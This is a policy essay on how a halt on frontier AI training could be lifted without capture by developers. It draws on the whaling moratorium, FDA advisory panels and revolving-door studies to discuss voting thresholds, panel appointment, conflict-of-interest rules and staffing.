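Both worries came up in a 2023 debate summarised in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*. The organisers couldn't find anyone to defend a simple six-month pause. One objection was that computer hardware would keep improving during the pause, so AI would leap forward all at once when it ended. Matthew Barnett, one of the participants, worried instead that a pause might never end, and pointed to supposedly temporary moratoria that had become permanent. Setting an end date also doesn't stop people pushing for an earlier one. The US government lifted its 2010 moratorium on deep-water drilling seven weeks before it was due to expire.

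A reasonable compromise is to keep the halt in force but require the decision-maker to vote on it every six months and publish the reasons. If the drafters insist on an end date, the countdown to it should pause whenever a developer's evidence is overdue. Results that arrive ten weeks late would then extend the halt by ten weeks, so the developer would gain nothing by stalling.

A halt can also weaken without any change to its rules. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. If that continued for two years, a run at the limit would produce a model that would have needed nine times as much computing at the start. A developer that wanted a looser halt would only have to keep officials from lowering the limit. Partly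 for this reason, their draft also restricts research into better algorithms.

### How many votes it should take

Suppose nine people decide whether to lift a halt, and four of them favour it on the merits. Under a simple majority, a developer lobbying to lift it needs one more vote. A three-quarters rule requires seven votes, so the developer needs three more. If its campaign has a one-in-five chance of winning over each of the five opponents, independently of the others, it would win over at least one 67% of the time, but three or more only 6% of the time.

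The same rule lets three members keep a halt that is no longer justified. Suppose the evidence improves until eight of the nine favour lifting. A rival that profits from the halt would then need to win over only two of those eight to block the decision. With the same one-in-five odds for each member, it would succeed 50% of the time. Under a simple majority it would need four, and would succeed only 6% of the time. The higher threshold therefore lowers the risk of lifting too early but raises the risk of lifting too late. That trade is worth making when wrongly resuming would do irreversible harm, as with publishing weights, but much less so for restoring access to a hosted model.

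These odds are right only if members decide independently. In practice they read the same papers and talk to each other, so one alarming claim about a foreign competitor might persuade three of them at once.

The default also matters, because it determines which side has to assemble the large majority:

| Rule for nine members | Votes required | Enough to end the halt | Enough to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
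| Lasts until lifted, simple majority | 5 to lift | 5 | 5 |
| Lasts until lifted, three quarters | 7 to lift | 7 | 3 |
| Lapses unless renewed, simple majority | 5 to renew | 5 | 5 |
| Lapses unless renewed, three quarters | 7 to renew | 3 | 7 |

With a simple majority and all nine members voting, the default makes no difference. But if one of the five opponents of lifting the halt is absent, the vote splits four to four. A halt that lasts until lifted then continues, while one that needs five votes for renewal ends. Absences matter even more if the rule counts only the votes cast. If four of the five opponents were absent, the vote could go four to one, and the developer would meet a three-quarters threshold without changing anyone's mind. A safer rule sets the threshold as a share of all members and fixes the number of members before the halt begins.

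### Forty years of the whaling moratorium

The International Whaling Commission decides most questions by simple majority, but changing its whaling regulations takes three quarters of the members voting, under the convention published on the US government's govinfo service. In 1982 the commission used that procedure to set commercial catches to zero. The moratorium continues each year unless three quarters vote to lift it, according to the Australian Parliament's *Report 83*.

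In June 2006, countries that wanted whaling to resume won a vote at the International Whaling Commission by 33 to 32, with one abstention, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development. The declaration they passed described the moratorium as a temporary measure adopted without advice from the commission's scientists, and many whale stocks as abundant. If a simple majority had been enough, they could have ended the moratorium by one vote. The rule required three quarters of the votes cast, or 49 of 65, so they were 16 short. Japan's deputy commissioner acknowledged that commercial whaling would still require a three-quarters majority, according to the Government of Saint Lucia's *Sustainable Use Countries Score Major Victory at IWC*.

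The Independent reported that, to get even that far, Japan had spent ten years securing the votes of small African and Caribbean countries in exchange for aid, and had brought three new states into the commission that year to vote on its side. In 2000 Atherton Martin, a minister in Dominica, had resigned and accused Japan of "international extortion", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Money, influence and the future of the world's whales*. Inter Press Service reported that the Japanese Whaling Association denied that aid was meant to influence votes, and pointed out that India, Brazil and other firm opponents of whaling received it too.

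That reply doesn't settle the matter, because Japan could give aid to its opponents and still pay extra to countries that changed sides. Dippel (2015), in *Foreign aid and voting in international organizations*, tested for this by using votes from 1991 to 2006 to compare the aid each country received before and after it joined the pro-whaling side. He also compared Japan's aid with that of the United States, Britain and France, which opposed whaling, so that he wouldn't mistake a change common to all donors for a reward for voting.

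Japanese aid was about $9 per person higher one year after a country joined and about $18 higher from the second year on, with no rise beforehand. For an island such as Dominica, with about 70,000 people, $18 per person comes to less than $1.3 million a year, which is small compared with what a developer could gain from ending a halt. Aid from the three anti-whaling donors ended up about $19 per person lower, but it had started falling years before the countries joined. Dippel therefore couldn't separate punishment from a decline already under way, and suspected that countries losing Western aid were more likely to join Japan's side.

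Jonathan Strand and John Tuman had studied the same question in a 2009 paper on small states in Latin America and the Caribbean, *Japanese Foreign Aid to Microstates and Voting in the International Whaling Commission*. Dippel objected that they looked only at Japanese aid and so had no other donor to compare it with. When he reran their analysis, the results did not hold once he allowed for lasting differences between countries, or for observations from the same country not being independent of each other. His own estimates are more convincing, although they aren't experimental and depend heavily on a few Caribbean islands.

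Japan had no hope of reaching the threshold, but Dippel argues that it still had reason to pay for votes because a simple majority was enough for lesser decisions. These included the 2006 declaration, which gave the pro-whaling side a publicity victory. A developer that can't get seven votes out of nine might likewise settle for five in favour of a resolution calling the halt unscientific, then use it to lobby the legislature. Japan also asked for secret ballots at every annual meeting from 2001 to 2006. A secret ballot makes it harder for a buyer to check that a vote was delivered, but it also helps a government that sold its vote hide this from voters at home, and Dippel thought the second effect might be the larger. Open votes are better for a panel deciding on AI, because its members should have to answer for their reasons.

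The whaling rule protected the moratorium from pressure, but it also made the moratorium very hard to lift on the merits. In 1993 the chair of the commission's scientific committee, Philip Hammond, resigned because members wouldn't adopt the method for setting safe catches that his committee had unanimously recommended. Many members object to killing whales at all, so no count of whales would change their votes. A high threshold also can't stop a country from leaving. Japan lost another vote in 2018, left the commission, and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters in 2019.

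### The votes in the AI treaty drafts

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* made it easier to change the limits on training for everyone than to exempt a single activity. This early draft came from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A council of 15 countries needed a two-thirds vote to exempt an activity such as medical technology, but only a majority of members present to change the training limits. Ten members made a quorum, so six votes could have been enough. A developer looking for a way round the limits would naturally aim for the easier vote. Ten of the seats would go to elected members serving two-year terms, some of them presumably small countries like those in Dippel's study.

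Under the same draft, a medium-sized training run could go ahead if the agency in charge didn't respond within 30 days. The agency could extend that period, but it would need enough staff to notice when it was about to end, so developers would have a reason to want the agency understaffed.

The later draft by Scher and colleagues, which MIRI's *Summary* (2026) condenses, gives control to a council that would at first consist of the United States and China. The existing limits stay unless both agree to change them. Scher and colleagues argue that this protects the agreement from short-term pressure to relax it. A company would indeed find it hard to win over two rival governments at once. But either government could refuse to lift the halt for reasons unrelated to safety, or trade its consent for lower tariffs.

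A country may withdraw on its own, with 12 months' notice, if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. An American developer would therefore do better to lobby Washington to leave than to try to persuade Beijing. The developer might not need much evidence, since a freeze fails the moment one side suspects the other of cheating, as Muhammad Amir argues in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*. Scher and colleagues try to discourage withdrawal by requiring the departing country to hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips during the notice period. That would be a strong deterrent if the other countries could enforce it, but it is doubtful that they could do so against the United States or China.

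### Lifting the halt in stages

Officials can lift a halt all at once or in steps. They might open access to approved testers first, then to a limited number of customers, then to everyone. They could also raise the limit on training compute gradually, which would reduce the sudden leap that critics of a fixed pause feared. Permission to publish weights has to come last.

A stage is useful only if it is long enough to reveal problems. The exit rule should define that length by the amount of use, because the number of days is a poor measure. If a fault appears once in a million sessions, a trial of 100,000 sessions has about a 10% chance of revealing it, while a trial of three million has about a 95% chance. Developers will probably ask for a number of days instead, because they can plan around a date.

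Lifting the whole halt at once gives lobbyists only one decision to influence and lets every company resume on the same day, but officials must then rely entirely on evidence from the halt itself. Lifting it in stages gives officials more evidence but also gives lobbyists more chances to apply pressure. Companies left out of the first stage will demand equal treatment, and a company that has signed up customers in one stage will fight harder against reversing it. In the 2023 debate, Nora Belrose predicted that as countries outside a pause caught up, political pressure to end it quickly would make a gradual lifting difficult. An exit rule that sets out the stages in advance makes it harder to skip one, although a government that is frightened enough will still do so.

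Each new stage should require a new vote with the full majority. Going back a stage should be easier, perhaps requiring only three of the nine members, or happening automatically after a specified kind of accident. A rival could exaggerate an incident to force a step back, so the step should expire after about a month unless a larger majority confirms it. Scher and colleagues give the head of their technical body a similar emergency power to change the limits immediately, for 30 days, if waiting would be a security risk. After that, both governments must approve the change, so either could end an emergency restriction by doing nothing.

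## Choosing the panel and setting its conflict-of-interest rules

A rule requiring seven votes out of nine offers little protection if one official can appoint seven people who already want the halt to end. The designer therefore has to decide who chooses the panel and what happens when a member has a conflict of interest, meaning a financial, career or institutional stake that could bias their judgment.

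### Who appoints the members

In March 2026 President Trump appointed the first members of his President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to the White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026). Only one of the 13, the physicist John Martinis, worked at a university, as Taylor (2026) reported in *White House Announces PCAST Members*. Eight of the others would be interested parties in almost any halt on frontier AI: the heads of the chip makers Nvidia and AMD, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, two senior figures from the cloud provider Oracle, Michael Dell, whose company sells servers, and Marc Andreessen, whose investment firm has a stake in OpenAI, according to the Revolving Door Project, a campaign group.

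The council is advisory and has no formal decision-making authority, as R&D World noted. If a president gave a council like this one the vote on ending a halt, with a three-quarters threshold, ten of the 13 members would have to agree. The eight would be a majority if they took part, but if they all stood aside, the other five could not reach ten.

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser and the council's co-chair, defended the choice by saying that it "unites America's brightest minds". Kenny Evans, a specialist in science policy at Rice University, said in Scientific American's *Trump’s new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires* (2026) that the council's membership has historically reflected each president's priorities, and that Trump could add 11 more members, which could change the balance. President Biden's council had 19 academic researchers among its 28 members. Reflecting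 a president's priorities is reasonable for a body that helps carry out the president's programme, but a panel that judges whether to end a halt shouldn't be designed to share those priorities.

One remedy is to split the appointments. A national academy, the legislature and the courts could each nominate people to a roster, and officials could draw the panel from it by lot. Suppose the roster has 40 names, six of whom would vote for a developer whatever the evidence. An official free to choose a panel of nine could seat all six, whereas a random draw would seat three or more of them only about 11% of the time. Lobbyists would also have 40 people to influence until the panel meets. But the draw wouldn't correct a roster that was lopsided to begin with.

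### What members must declare

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has used panels of outside experts for decades, and most of these experts need some contact with industry to do their jobs. Before each meeting, members fill in a form covering their investments, employment, patents, research contracts and grants, as well as consulting, speaking and writing in the previous 12 months. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006), a study of the system, notes that the form also asks about interests still under negotiation, which should cover job offers.

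A disclosure form that covers only the previous twelve months doesn't go back far enough for a vote on lifting a halt. If the halt lasts 18 months, a consultant whom a developer paid until the day it began would have nothing to declare by the time of the vote. Requiring members to declare all interests since a fixed date, perhaps three years before the halt began, would close that gap. The form can't cover jobs that companies offer after the vote, so members should also promise not to work for any interested company for a couple of years afterwards, although this will put some good candidates off.

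Panel members who hold equity in AI companies should declare more than its current value. Suppose a former employee holds options to buy shares at $80 when they are worth $100, a profit of $20 per option. If the end of the halt pushed the share price up by 10%, to $110, the profit would rise by 50%, to $30. Members should therefore declare how many options they hold, the price at which they can buy and the dates on which any unvested equity vests. A threshold set as a percentage of the company would be useless. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* describes US research funders that used thresholds of $10,000 in annual income or 5% of a company's equity. At Anthropic's valuation of $965 billion, 5% would be worth about $48 billion.

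A spouse's shares or job can create as serious a conflict of interest as the member's own. Ordinary savings are harder to deal with, because a fund that tracks the whole market gives its owner a stake in AI. US ethics rules exempt diversified funds, and excluding everyone with a pension would rule out almost every candidate. The sensible course is to require members to disclose large holdings in such funds but still let them serve.

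Panel members must also name the companies on the form. In 2002 the FDA began requiring members at meetings on specific products to disclose the type and value of each conflict, and whether it involved the product's maker or a competitor. Compliance with those requirements reached at least 94%. But the new rules didn't require the competitor's name, and Lurie and colleagues found that the share of conflicts for which members named the competitor fell from 54% to 1%. The FDA also refused to give the researchers the forms themselves. Well before a vote on lifting the halt, an ethics office should check each form against company records and publish it. That office should report to someone other than the official who appoints the panel.

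### The 2005 painkiller panel

Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in September 2004 because of heart risks. In February 2005 the FDA asked 32 outside experts whether Vioxx could return, and whether two similar drugs from Pfizer, Bextra and Celebrex, should stay on sale. The chair, Alastair Wood, called Vioxx "substantially worse than the others". An FDA scientist, David Graham, had estimated that it caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States, according to CBS News' *Was Painkiller Panel Stacked?*

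The panel voted 17 to 15 for Vioxx's return. A week later the New York Times reported a review by the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, which had found that ten of the members had recently consulted for the drugs' makers. California Healthline's *10 Members of FDA Advisory Committee on COX-2 Inhibitors Had Past Ties* summarised the votes:

| Drug | Full panel | Ten members with ties | The other 22 |
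|---|---|---|---|
| Vioxx | 17 to 15 for return | 9 to 1 for | 8 to 14 against |
| Bextra | 17 to 13 for staying, two abstaining | 9 to 1 for | 8 to 12 against, two abstaining |
| Celebrex | 31 to 1 for staying | 10 to 0 for | 21 to 1 for |

If the ties had been unrelated to the Vioxx vote, there would have been only about a 0.6% chance of at least nine of those ten people being on the winning side. So the ties and the votes were almost certainly connected, but that doesn't establish that money changed anyone's mind. The FDA had combined its arthritis committee with its drug safety committee, and doctors who treat arthritis may be more likely both to consult for painkiller makers and to value another painkiller. Eight of the ten said their ties hadn't influenced them, and the other two declined to comment. Some said that most or all of the research money had gone to their universities.

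The FDA had known that panel members might have conflicts. Before each meeting, an official read a statement excusing them because the agenda concerned "issues of broad applicability" and no product was up for approval. But the panel then voted on three named drugs. An official could make the same argument about a general halt on AI, since it affects every developer, and the argument would be just as wrong. The conflict rules should apply to any vote on ending a halt, however many companies the halt covers.

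Under a three-quarters rule, both close votes would have failed, since 24 of the 32 members would have had to agree. Even after the vote, Merck needed the FDA to approve a revised label before it could sell Vioxx again, as California Healthline's *FDA Advisory Committee Recommends COX-2 Inhibitors Remain on Market* reported. The company never brought the drug back. In April 2005 the FDA went against the panel and asked Pfizer to withdraw Bextra, citing heart risks, rare but serious skin reactions and the lack of any proven advantage over similar drugs. Pfizer complied. Celebrex stayed on sale with a stronger warning.

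The agency could correct the panel because the vote was only advice. However, *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* found that the FDA followed its panels in most cases from 2010 to 2021, and that when it disagreed, it was more likely than they were to favour approval. A panel whose vote legally ends a halt would have no agency above it to correct a mistake.

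### What the larger studies found

Lurie and colleagues examined 221 meetings of FDA drug committees held between 2001 and 2004. At least one member or voting consultant declared a conflict at 73% of the meetings, but members recused themselves (stood aside) in only 1% of their appearances. At the 76 meetings where the team could analyse votes on specific products, removing everyone with a conflict would not have reversed any result.

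This result is weaker evidence for the FDA's conflict rules than the agency's supporters suggested. They called it proof that the rules were working, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed*. Of the 76 votes, 34 were unanimous, so no exclusion could have reversed them, and at many of the rest nobody had a conflict. That leaves 23 meetings at which excluding members with conflicts might have changed the outcome. By the rule of thumb used for testing safeguards, no reversals in 23 cases is compatible with a true reversal rate as high as 3/23, or about 13%. The 2005 painkiller meeting fell outside the study's dates, and the voting analysis would have left it out anyway because the FDA had classed it as a general meeting.

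In the same study, members with any conflict at those 23 meetings were about 10% more likely than their colleagues to vote for the drug. This figure compares individual votes, so it doesn't show how often meetings would have ended differently, although Lurie and colleagues describe it as a 10% greater likelihood that the meeting would favour the drug. The clearest effect was among members with ties to a competitor, who were 20% more likely to support the drug, against their apparent interest. Ties to the drug's own maker showed no clear effect, but the study could test this at only 11 meetings.

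The FDA seized on the competitor result as evidence that members were not voting for their own financial interests. It then commissioned a larger analysis, *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues, 2009), which extended the data to early 2008 and to medical devices and biological products. The analysis found no evidence that a financial interest increased votes in favour of that interest. Both sides had a stake in the question. The FDA was paying for a study of its own panels, and Lurie worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the agency over disclosure. Lurie and colleagues plausibly explained the odd competitor result by suggesting that taking money from any drug company may be a sign of a generally friendly attitude to the industry.

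Pham-Kanter (2014) had far more data, with 15,739 votes cast by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011, and she distinguished more finely between types of ties. Members with a financial interest only in the company whose product was under review had 1.49 times the odds of voting for it compared with members who had no ties. The odds ratio was 1.16 for members with interests in both the company and its competitors, a difference that could easily be chance, and 4.97 for members who sat on advisory boards for that company alone. If a member with no ties had a 50% chance of voting yes, a member with a tie only to the company would have about a 60% chance, and one on its advisory board about 83%.

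These results don't contradict Lurie's, because a rise from 50% to 60% is well within the range of effects that Lurie couldn't rule out with 11 meetings. Pham-Kanter's study is the better guide because it is larger, but it too is observational, and a company may invite people onto its advisory board because they already like its products. Even so, a member who will probably vote for the company is a poor choice for a panel, whether the money or the opinion came first.

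Her reassuring result about members with several ties may not apply to a halt on all frontier training. In drug approval, a competitor often loses when a new product succeeds, so ties to both companies may roughly cancel out. The same could be true of a halt on one company, such as the June 2026 controls on Anthropic. But under a general halt, most developers want training to resume, so a researcher who consults for four of them has four ties that favor resuming.

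### Matching the response to the tie

Disclosure alone lets other people discount a member's opinion, but it leaves the vote in place. The FDA's 2002 rules made declarations much more detailed and had little effect on how many members had conflicts. Recusal removes a member from one decision, and exclusion keeps the person off the panel altogether. A non-voting seat allows someone to explain the technology and answer questions before leaving the room for the deliberation. A reasonable set of defaults for a resumption decision might be:

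| Tie to an interested company | Response |
|---|---|
| Current job, board seat or paid advisory role | Exclusion |
| Shares, options or unvested equity | Exclusion unless sold or given up before appointment |
| Consulting or a personal grant since the starting date | Non-voting seat |
| Past work on one model or safeguard now under review | Recusal from votes on it |
| Company grant to another part of the member's university | Disclosure |
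| Job that ended before the starting date, with no equity left | Disclosure |

A spouse's job or shares would count as the member's own. "Interested company" has to include investors, chip makers and rivals the halt doesn't cover, as well as groups that campaign for or against it. Members who represent the public need the same scrutiny. The FDA has given less attention to patient and consumer representatives whose organisations take money from drug companies, as Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) point out in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*.

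Someone who signed a public statement for or against a slowdown has an opinion but may have nothing to gain from the decision. A rule that excluded everyone with a known view would leave a panel of people who had thought little about the subject. The appointing bodies can instead balance opposing views on the panel.

Recusals can also make it impossible to reach the required vote. If lifting the halt takes seven votes out of nine and three members recuse themselves, the remaining six can't lift it even if they all agree. A rival that profits from the halt would then have good reason to look for conflicts of interest. The panel needs alternates, drawn from the same roster and already checked for conflicts, to replace anyone who is recused.

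### Waivers and David Sacks

A waiver is official permission to take part despite a conflict of interest. Under a US criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 208, a federal employee may not work personally and substantially on a particular matter that would affect his own finances or those of his spouse, minor children or an organisation with which he is negotiating for a job. The official who appointed him can waive the ban if the interest is "not so substantial" that it is likely to affect the integrity of his work. For a member of a federal advisory committee, the official can also waive it if the need for the member's services outweighs the potential conflict. The decision on a waiver is therefore made by an official who already wants the expert on the panel and so has a reason to grant it.

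The waivers given to David Sacks show how broad this discretion can be. He advised the White House on AI and cryptocurrency as a special government employee, a category meant for people who work no more than 130 days a year, while remaining a partner at his investment firm, Craft Ventures. His March 2025 waiver on cryptocurrency relied on his remaining interests in the industry being less than 3.8% of his investments, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025). Even after selling their stakes in Meta and xAI, he and his firm kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to The Public's Radio's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments*. Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, compared the waivers to "a presidential pardon in advance".

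Sacks replied that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of investments at a substantial cost to himself, and that the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers and found no conflicts. His lawyers added that he had taken every step the office thought necessary, according to The Block's *White House AI and crypto czar David Sacks* (2025). But a person with no conflicts doesn't need a waiver, and in the waiver for his cryptocurrency investments the White House acknowledged that he could affect their value. It judged them too small a part of his wealth to matter. It also stressed that the decision was its own, although it had to consult the ethics office.

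Measuring a conflict against a person's total wealth favours the very rich. For someone with $1 billion in investments, 3.8% is $38 million. At the time of Lurie's study, the FDA's rules also automatically excluded anyone with more than $100,000 in an affected company. A resumption panel should have a dollar limit too, with no waivers above it. Below it, only an office independent of the appointing official should be able to grant waivers, and it should publish its reasons before the meeting and allow the person to advise but not to vote.

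Anyone who privately advises the decision-maker on ending a halt should also make the same declarations as a panel member, whatever their title, because people can keep their influence when their role changes. Sacks stepped back from day-to-day work in June 2026, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). By July he was no longer AI czar but still co-chaired the president's council, according to the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026). In September, CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* still called him a top Trump adviser on AI.

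### Stricter rules in Europe and in tobacco control

The EU's rules are stricter. Article 68 of its AI Act sets up a scientific panel of experts who must be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models to get a seat, whereas in the US system an official can waive a conflict afterwards. Each expert must also publish a declaration of interests. The panel can alert the European Commission's AI Office to a model that may pose serious risks across the EU. The Commission then decides what to do, and can restrict the model or have it withdrawn. Article 68 doesn't mention providers' investors, however, so a panel on ending a halt would need a broader definition of independence.

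The strictest model is the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty. Under Article 5.3, governments must protect their tobacco policies from the industry's "commercial and other vested interests". Guidelines that the treaty's members adopted in 2008 advise governments to keep industry employees off committees that set tobacco or public health policy. Governments are also advised to meet companies only when strictly necessary, to hold those meetings openly, and to treat state-owned tobacco companies like private ones. The United States has signed the treaty but never ratified it.

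The guidelines are based on the view that the industry's interests and public health can never be reconciled. That is reasonable for cigarettes, which regulators can judge without the manufacturers' help. It fits frontier AI less well, because the models have large benefits and the developers hold much of the evidence about their risks. Barring company employees from voting would still make sense, but cutting off most contact would leave the panel without much of that evidence. The advice on state-owned companies is useful here, because the same reasoning implies that an official from a defence agency that wants a model for its own operations shouldn't get a vote merely for being a public servant.

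### Would strict rules exclude the people who understand AI?

The most serious objection to strict rules is that qualified people without industry ties are hard to find. John Farrar, a neurologist on the 2005 panel who had received research funds from Pfizer, thought the FDA would struggle to find good people "who never spoke to a pharmaceutical company". One FDA panel assessed the heart risks of a diabetes drug, muraglitazar, without a cardiologist, partly because the committee's only cardiologist had a conflict. The problem may be worse in AI than in medicine, since much of the knowledge about frontier models never leaves the companies.

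Lurie and colleagues answered that 7 of the 16 committees they studied had kept their conflict rates at or below 20%, which suggested to them that panels could be largely or even completely free of conflicts. Their figures better support "largely", since the lowest rate was 10%. Drug regulators can also recruit from thousands of teaching hospitals, and the AI field has nothing comparable.

The panel's voting members don't need to cover every kind of expertise. Suppose 200 people could competently weigh the evidence on a halt, and 60% of them have disqualifying ties. That leaves 80, and if a quarter are willing to serve, there are 20 people for nine seats and their alternates. But if only ten people understand a particular way in which a model might evade its safeguards, and nine work for developers, a strict rule leaves one, who may decline. The nine can explain the problem from non-voting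 seats, while voting members who specialize in statistics, computer security or accident investigation judge how strong the evidence is. Many specialists in those fields have never worked for an AI company.

Under this arrangement, a brilliant engineer can still sway the panel without voting, particularly if nobody else in the room can tell when the engineer is wrong. Inviting experts from competing companies helps when the companies' interests differ, as they do when the halt covers only one of them. Under a general halt, the panel should also hear from someone who has recently left the industry and sold any shares, and it should pay a specialist to look for flaws in what the companies' experts have told it.

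Strict rules also give companies a way to remove experts they dislike. A developer could offer small grants or free computing to a hundred university researchers, and each one who accepted would lose the chance to vote. Drawing up the roster before any halt begins makes this harder, because the researchers on it would know what they would lose by accepting. The rules could also let a researcher keep the seat by returning a small grant within a month, but bar anyone who then accepted another.

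## Staffing the decision and paying for expertise

Nine panel members can't read every test log, so they will rely on staff to choose the documents, summarise the research and draft the options. Strict conflict-of-interest rules for the panel achieve little if its staff have the same conflicts. Staff who come from the industry or hope to work there can introduce bias, and so can industry-funded research, even when everyone involved is acting in good faith.

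### How an honest bias reaches the vote

Suppose an analyst joins the panel's staff after four years at a frontier developer. A safeguard test gives an odd result. Her old team always blamed results like this on the test, so she puts it in an appendix. Her colleague has never worked for a developer but would like to. He has to describe a safeguard that failed three times in 10,000 attempts, when the exit rule allows one. He could write "rare failures" or "three times the limit". Both are true, and he chooses the first because he sees no reason to make enemies. Their manager then cuts the report from 40 pages to four and drops the appendix. The panel votes on a summary that contains no false statements but omits the odd result and doesn't say that the safeguard exceeded the failure limit.

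Funded research can mislead the same staff even if they have no ties. Suppose researchers run 40 studies of a safeguard, and half find that it fails. All 20 favourable studies are published, but only five of the unfavourable ones are, because the sponsor's contracts let it delay publication until it has fixed the flaw. Such a clause can be responsible, since publishing a flaw helps attackers. But a staff member who reads every published study will find that 20 out of 25, or 80%, favour the safeguard, compared with 50% of all the studies run.

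### Does the hope of a job make officials lenient?

Economists have two theories about the revolving door. If companies hire officials for their goodwill or connections, an official who wants a job has a reason to go easy on them. If companies hire for skill, the official has a reason to be tough, because a hard case is a chance to show that skill.

The best evidence of leniency toward future employers comes from the US patent office. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked more than a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and the firms, mostly law firms, that later hired some of those examiners. The office allocates applications almost at random within each specialist unit, so examiners could not simply pick out the easy ones from a favoured firm. Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them.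 At that rate, an examiner who normally grants 60 applications out of 100 would grant about 68 to 71 to a future employer.

The examiners were also lenient to firms that might have hired them but didn't. Grant rates were 6.2% to 11% higher for other firms in the same ZIP code as the eventual employer, and the main effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring. The extra patents seem to have been worse, since those that examiners granted to their future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that the results don't imply an explicit deal, because a tacit understanding or a social norm would produce the same figures. The pay gap was modest by AI standards. With incentive pay, an examiner with two years' experience earned roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a newly hired patent attorney could earn $160,000.

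Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, mostly did the opposite. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2015) traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31% left for private law firms. The study measured toughness by the damages collected, whether criminal proceedings followed and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive.

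SEC lawyers who later joined firms that specialised in defending clients against the agency had been tougher while they worked at the SEC. Compared with the cases of lawyers who joined a middling firm, the cases of those who joined one at the 75th percentile of specialisation had 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of charges against the chief executive. On a few of the measures, however, enforcement was weaker when these lawyers were based in Washington, close to senior officials, or later joined firms that already employed many former SEC staff.

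The study covers only what happened after the SEC had filed charges. A lawyer who wanted to help a future employer could have dropped a case before then, and the SEC doesn't release data on people it investigated but never charged. Michael Smallberg of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, told The New York Times that his group had found contacts between current and former staff long before cases reached litigation. deHaan and colleagues checked indirectly by looking at prominent cases, which the SEC would have found hard to drop, and found no sign of leniency. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, still judged the research inconclusive on whether these moves had weakened the SEC.

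The two results may differ because the jobs reward different things. An SEC lawyer builds a reputation by winning hard cases in public. A patent examiner who refuses an application costs the firm's client money, and hardly anyone notices the skill. A resumption decision would involve staff in both positions. Someone who finds ways around a model's safeguards has good reason to do it well, since developers hire people for that skill. Someone who drafts the recommendation on a company's request to resume is more like the patent examiner, so the rules on future jobs should be strictest for people who draft recommendations.

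Former officials can also sell access to those still in office. *Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) studied Washington lobbyists who had once worked for a member of Congress. When a senator left office, the revenue of lobbyists who had worked for them fell by 24%, or about $182,000 a year for a typical lobbyist. The lobbyists still knew just as much about how Congress works, so clients must have been paying partly for the connection. The fall was larger when the senator had sat on a powerful committee. For former staff of the House of Representatives, the overall estimate was smaller and could have been due to chance.

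The other three quarters of the revenue survived, and much of it may have paid for real expertise. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues measured what clients paid, which doesn't establish that the access changed any law. Applied to a halt, their result implies that a panel member's former aide is worth most to a developer while that member still has a vote on lifting it.

### Turnover at the US testing centre

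The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's body for testing AI models, has already had most of these staffing problems. It began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, reached agreements that let the institute test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release, then left in February 2025 (Insurance Journal, 2025). She later joined Anthropic as head of "beneficial deployments" (Goldman, 2026, *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*). Nothing on the public record suggests that she favoured the company while in office, and she left soon after a change of president, when many appointees need new jobs. But the patent study is a reason to worry when an official negotiates with a company and then goes to work for it.

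The Trump administration renamed the institute in June 2025. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to lead it. *Third AI leader out in a year*, from Straight Arrow News, reports that he was out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic. MeriTalk cited a Washington Post report that the White House had only then realized where he used to work. The Commerce Department gave a milder account in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), saying that Burns was still going through the hiring process when it decided to "move in a different direction".

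An ethics office would have had a legitimate concern about Burns because he had been on Anthropic's technical staff since December 2024 and would have overseen tests of its models and its rivals' models. The usual response would be to make him sell any shares and recuse himself from Anthropic's cases, and perhaps from its competitors' too. The same rule would apply to a candidate from Google or OpenAI.

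The timing also suggests a political motive. The administration was in a legal battle with Anthropic over the company's limits on military use, and it had given David Sacks waivers. An exclusion is more likely to be about ethics than politics if a written rule existed beforehand and officials also applied it to people from companies they liked. Without a rule applied that evenly, a government that wanted a halt to end, or to continue, could use conflicts of interest as an excuse to remove experts who disagreed.

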